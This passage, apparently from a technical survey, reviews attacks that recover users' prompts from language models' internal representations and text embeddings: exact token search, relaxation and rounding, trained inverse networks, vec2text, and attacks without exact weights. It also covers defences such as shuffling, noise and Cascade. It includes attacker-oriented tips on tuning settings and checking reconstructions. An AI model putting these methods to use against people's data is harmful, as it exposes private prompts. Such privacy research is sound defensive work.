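| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92% |

Without shuffling, the attack recovers most of the text even under noise that ruins the model. Shuffling with a little noise appears to stop the attack without hurting performance, since differences of a few points on LiveBench are within the benchmark's normal variation. The noise probably changes the order of the sorted numbers enough to spoil the comparison. Thomas and colleagues warn that a stronger version of their attack might still succeed.

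*Hidden No More* proposes a different defence, Cascade, which divides the token positions among several parties so that no single party receives the whole sequence. The paper reports that Cascade resists both the paper's own attack and earlier ones.

### Relaxing the tokens and rounding

The other kind of search uses gradients throughout. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) adjusted a weighted mixture of tokens, as Onoo and colleagues did, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method recovered no correct tokens from layer 2. They attributed this to local minima, since the search has to adjust a score for every token in a large vocabulary at every position.

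They replaced it with two other searches. Embedding Recovery starts with embeddings of zero and adjusts them until the representation matches the target. Then, at each position, it picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the adjusted one. This works at shallow layers, but by layer 8 the gradients reach around 10¹² and the search becomes unstable.

For deeper layers, Token Basis Selection builds each embedding as a weighted sum of fixed directions and optimises only the coefficients. On Llama 3, this means optimising 4,096 coefficients per token instead of 128,000 scores. The directions have small entries, and backpropagation multiplies each gradient by them, which keeps it from exploding. The search also keeps the coefficients within bounds.

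The table shows results for 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens on the 32-layer Llama 2. Token F1 measures how much the tokens of the two texts overlap, from 0 to 100. Similarity uses a separate model to compare their meanings, also up to 100.

| Search | Layer | Exact prompts | Token F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 | 94.2 |
| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 | 95.7 |
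| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 | 91.0 |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 | 81.3 |

Exact wording needs its own score, as the two rows for layer 8 show. Embedding Recovery gets more tokens right and comes closer to the meaning, but Token Basis Selection recovers eight times as many prompts word for word. Embedding Recovery tends to add stray tokens, such as "två017" in place of "2/2/2017".

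Token Basis Selection also works on very long prompts. Dong and colleagues tested it on the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical and two programming datasets, inverting the middle layer of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). With the best settings, token F1 was 97.9 and 96.7 on the medical sets and between 92 and 95 on the programming sets. The method recovered none of the prompts word for word. Token F1 was 86.9 on the longest prompt, a medical question of 4,112 tokens.

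Prompts were easier to recover from other models. The same search exactly recovered 64 per cent of long prompts in one of the programming datasets from layer 14 of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model with 28 layers.

Reconstruction quality depends heavily on the settings. On one programming dataset, raising the step size from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered token F1 from 76 to 50. Dong and colleagues could choose the best settings by comparing reconstructions with the originals, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But an attacker with the weights could choose the settings that give the lowest representation distance, and these would probably be similar.

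Relaxing and rounding does much worse than testing tokens exactly, although both need the same access. Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7 per cent of prompts exactly at layer 26 of Llama 3.1, whereas Token Basis Selection recovered 27.4 per cent at layer 24 of Llama 2. The models and prompts differ, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, rounding gave "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend", whose embedding was the third closest to the vector the search found. An attacker could have run the three closest tokens through the client part and kept the one that matched the representation. Dong and colleagues suggest keeping several candidates in this way. They also write that checking a reconstruction may be infeasible because the attacker lacks the original, but an attacker who has the weights needs only the representation to check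 it.

### Training a network to read the vectors

A trained inverse network for text takes a language model's representation vectors and writes out the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) built several in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, to test a research method rather than to attack a model. In this method, a second model describes the first one's representations in words. Li and colleagues suspected that these descriptions might simply repeat information from the input.

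Inverse networks were trained on 8.8 million web passages to recover text from the layer 15 representations of Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each with about 8 billion parameters. They were tested on short factual phrases, a kind of text they had not seen in training. BLEU scores the overlap of word sequences between the recovered and original text from 0 to 100.

| Target model | Inverse network | Vectors received | BLEU |
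|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | All tokens | 95.5 |
| Ministral | Ministral | All tokens | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | T5 | Last token only | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | Last token only | 6.5 |
| Ministral | T5 | Last token only | 4.4 |
| Ministral | Ministral | Last token only | 3.5 |

The networks reproduced the text almost word for word when given every vector, but when given only the last one they kept its form and got facts wrong. For example, they changed the date of a release in the United States from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003, and replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium in a phrase about a team moving there in 2005. Both reconstructions read well, so an attacker who cannot check them would have no reason to doubt the date.

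Despite these low scores, the injectivity theorem implies that the last vector usually identifies the prompt, at least before rounding. Li and colleagues stopped training T5 after two days, before it had converged, and say that longer training might help.

Their suspicion about the descriptions was largely justified. On most of the six tasks, an ordinary language model given the text reconstructed from all the vectors answered questions about that text roughly as accurately as the specialised model that read the vectors directly.

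They estimate that training an inverse network for all the vectors took at least 96 GPU hours. The exact search takes two minutes per 50-token prompt, so it would process about 2,900 prompts in that time. The trained network therefore saves computing time only if an attacker has more prompts than that.

### A single vector for a whole text

Many databases store a single vector for each document, called a text embedding, so that people can search by meaning. The token-by-token search cannot work on a text embedding because there is no separate vector for the first token.

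*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced vec2text, which gets round this by repeated correction. It works as follows:

1. A trained network, the inverter, turns the embedding into a first draft of the text.
2. The attacker runs the draft through the embedding model to get the draft's own embedding.
3. A second trained network, the corrector, receives the draft, its embedding and the target embedding, and writes a better draft. The attacker repeats the last two steps.

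In its best setting, vec2text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Like GLASS++ and DRAG++ for images, it learns from public pairs of inputs and representations, and compares the embeddings of its candidates with the target embedding. It doesn't need the embedding model's weights or gradients, but it queries the model once for each correction.

Exact recovery depends mostly on repeating the correction. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) replicated the experiments and got similar results, with a BLEU of 49.4 after one correction against 50.7 in the original. At that point the two studies had recovered only 1 and 0 per cent of the texts exactly.

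The 92 per cent applies to short texts. Embedding models accept thousands of tokens, but the 2023 paper leaves longer texts to future work. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests vec2text on commercial embedding models, with different data and settings, so it is not a direct replication. It uses no other attack, and a different one might change which models are easiest to invert.

### When the attacker lacks the weights

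Token-by-token search depends on reproducing the representations from the client's part of the model almost exactly. If the owner has fine-tuned a public model, the attacker's copy of the public version produces slightly different representations.

Dong and colleagues first worked out which public model the target came from. A fine-tuned model's representations stay close to its parent's, and small networks trained on each parent's representations identified the model family almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned their own copy to imitate the target, using prompts they had submitted to it, and ran Token Basis Selection on the copy.

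On the mental-health prompts, token F1 was 43 for a medical version of Llama 3 and 31 for Llama 3.1, compared with 98 when the attacker had the exact weights. Without the imitation step, the scores were 32 and 28. Small differences in the weights change the recovered embeddings enough for the nearest token to be the wrong one.

The same kind of mismatch reduced accuracy much less for a trained network. Dong and colleagues trained T5 on representations from Llama 3.1 and applied it to Llama 3 without retraining. Token F1 was 79 on the mental-health prompts, though the two tests used different numbers of prompts and ran in opposite directions between the models. It was 41 on programming prompts, because the 9,485 training examples covered general topics and taught the network little about code. The search with exact weights does not depend on the topic in this way, since it is not trained on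 public text.

Trained networks also did worse as prompts got longer:

| Test prompts | Average length | Exact prompts | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 26 tokens | 61.4% | 96.9 |
| General requests | 89 tokens | 13.0% | 65.8 |
| Synthetic prompts | 177 tokens | 0% | 72.9 |

The last two sets also come from different collections than the training data, so length is not the only cause. The search makes errors by inserting tokens from other languages or picking near-synonyms, which makes the text hard to read but leaves most of it in place. The trained network writes fluent text but sometimes leaves out whole sentences, usually from the middle or the end.

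*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) studies systems that divide a language model among several computers. One attacker it considers can make only a few queries and has no similar text to train on.

As with images, the trained network tolerates noise better than optimisation does. When Dong and colleagues added Laplace noise to the representations, Token Basis Selection recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest setting, while the trained network still worked at noise levels that only slightly reduced the model's accuracy. Setting 70 per cent or more of the values to zero brought the model close to random guessing on a multiple-choice test, but the trained network's reconstructions still had a similarity above 70.

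In another of their tests, reconstructions of programming prompts had a similarity of 77 but a token F1 of only 28 and a BLEU of 0.1. A similarity of 70 may therefore mean that the attacker learned the topic of a message but very little of its wording.
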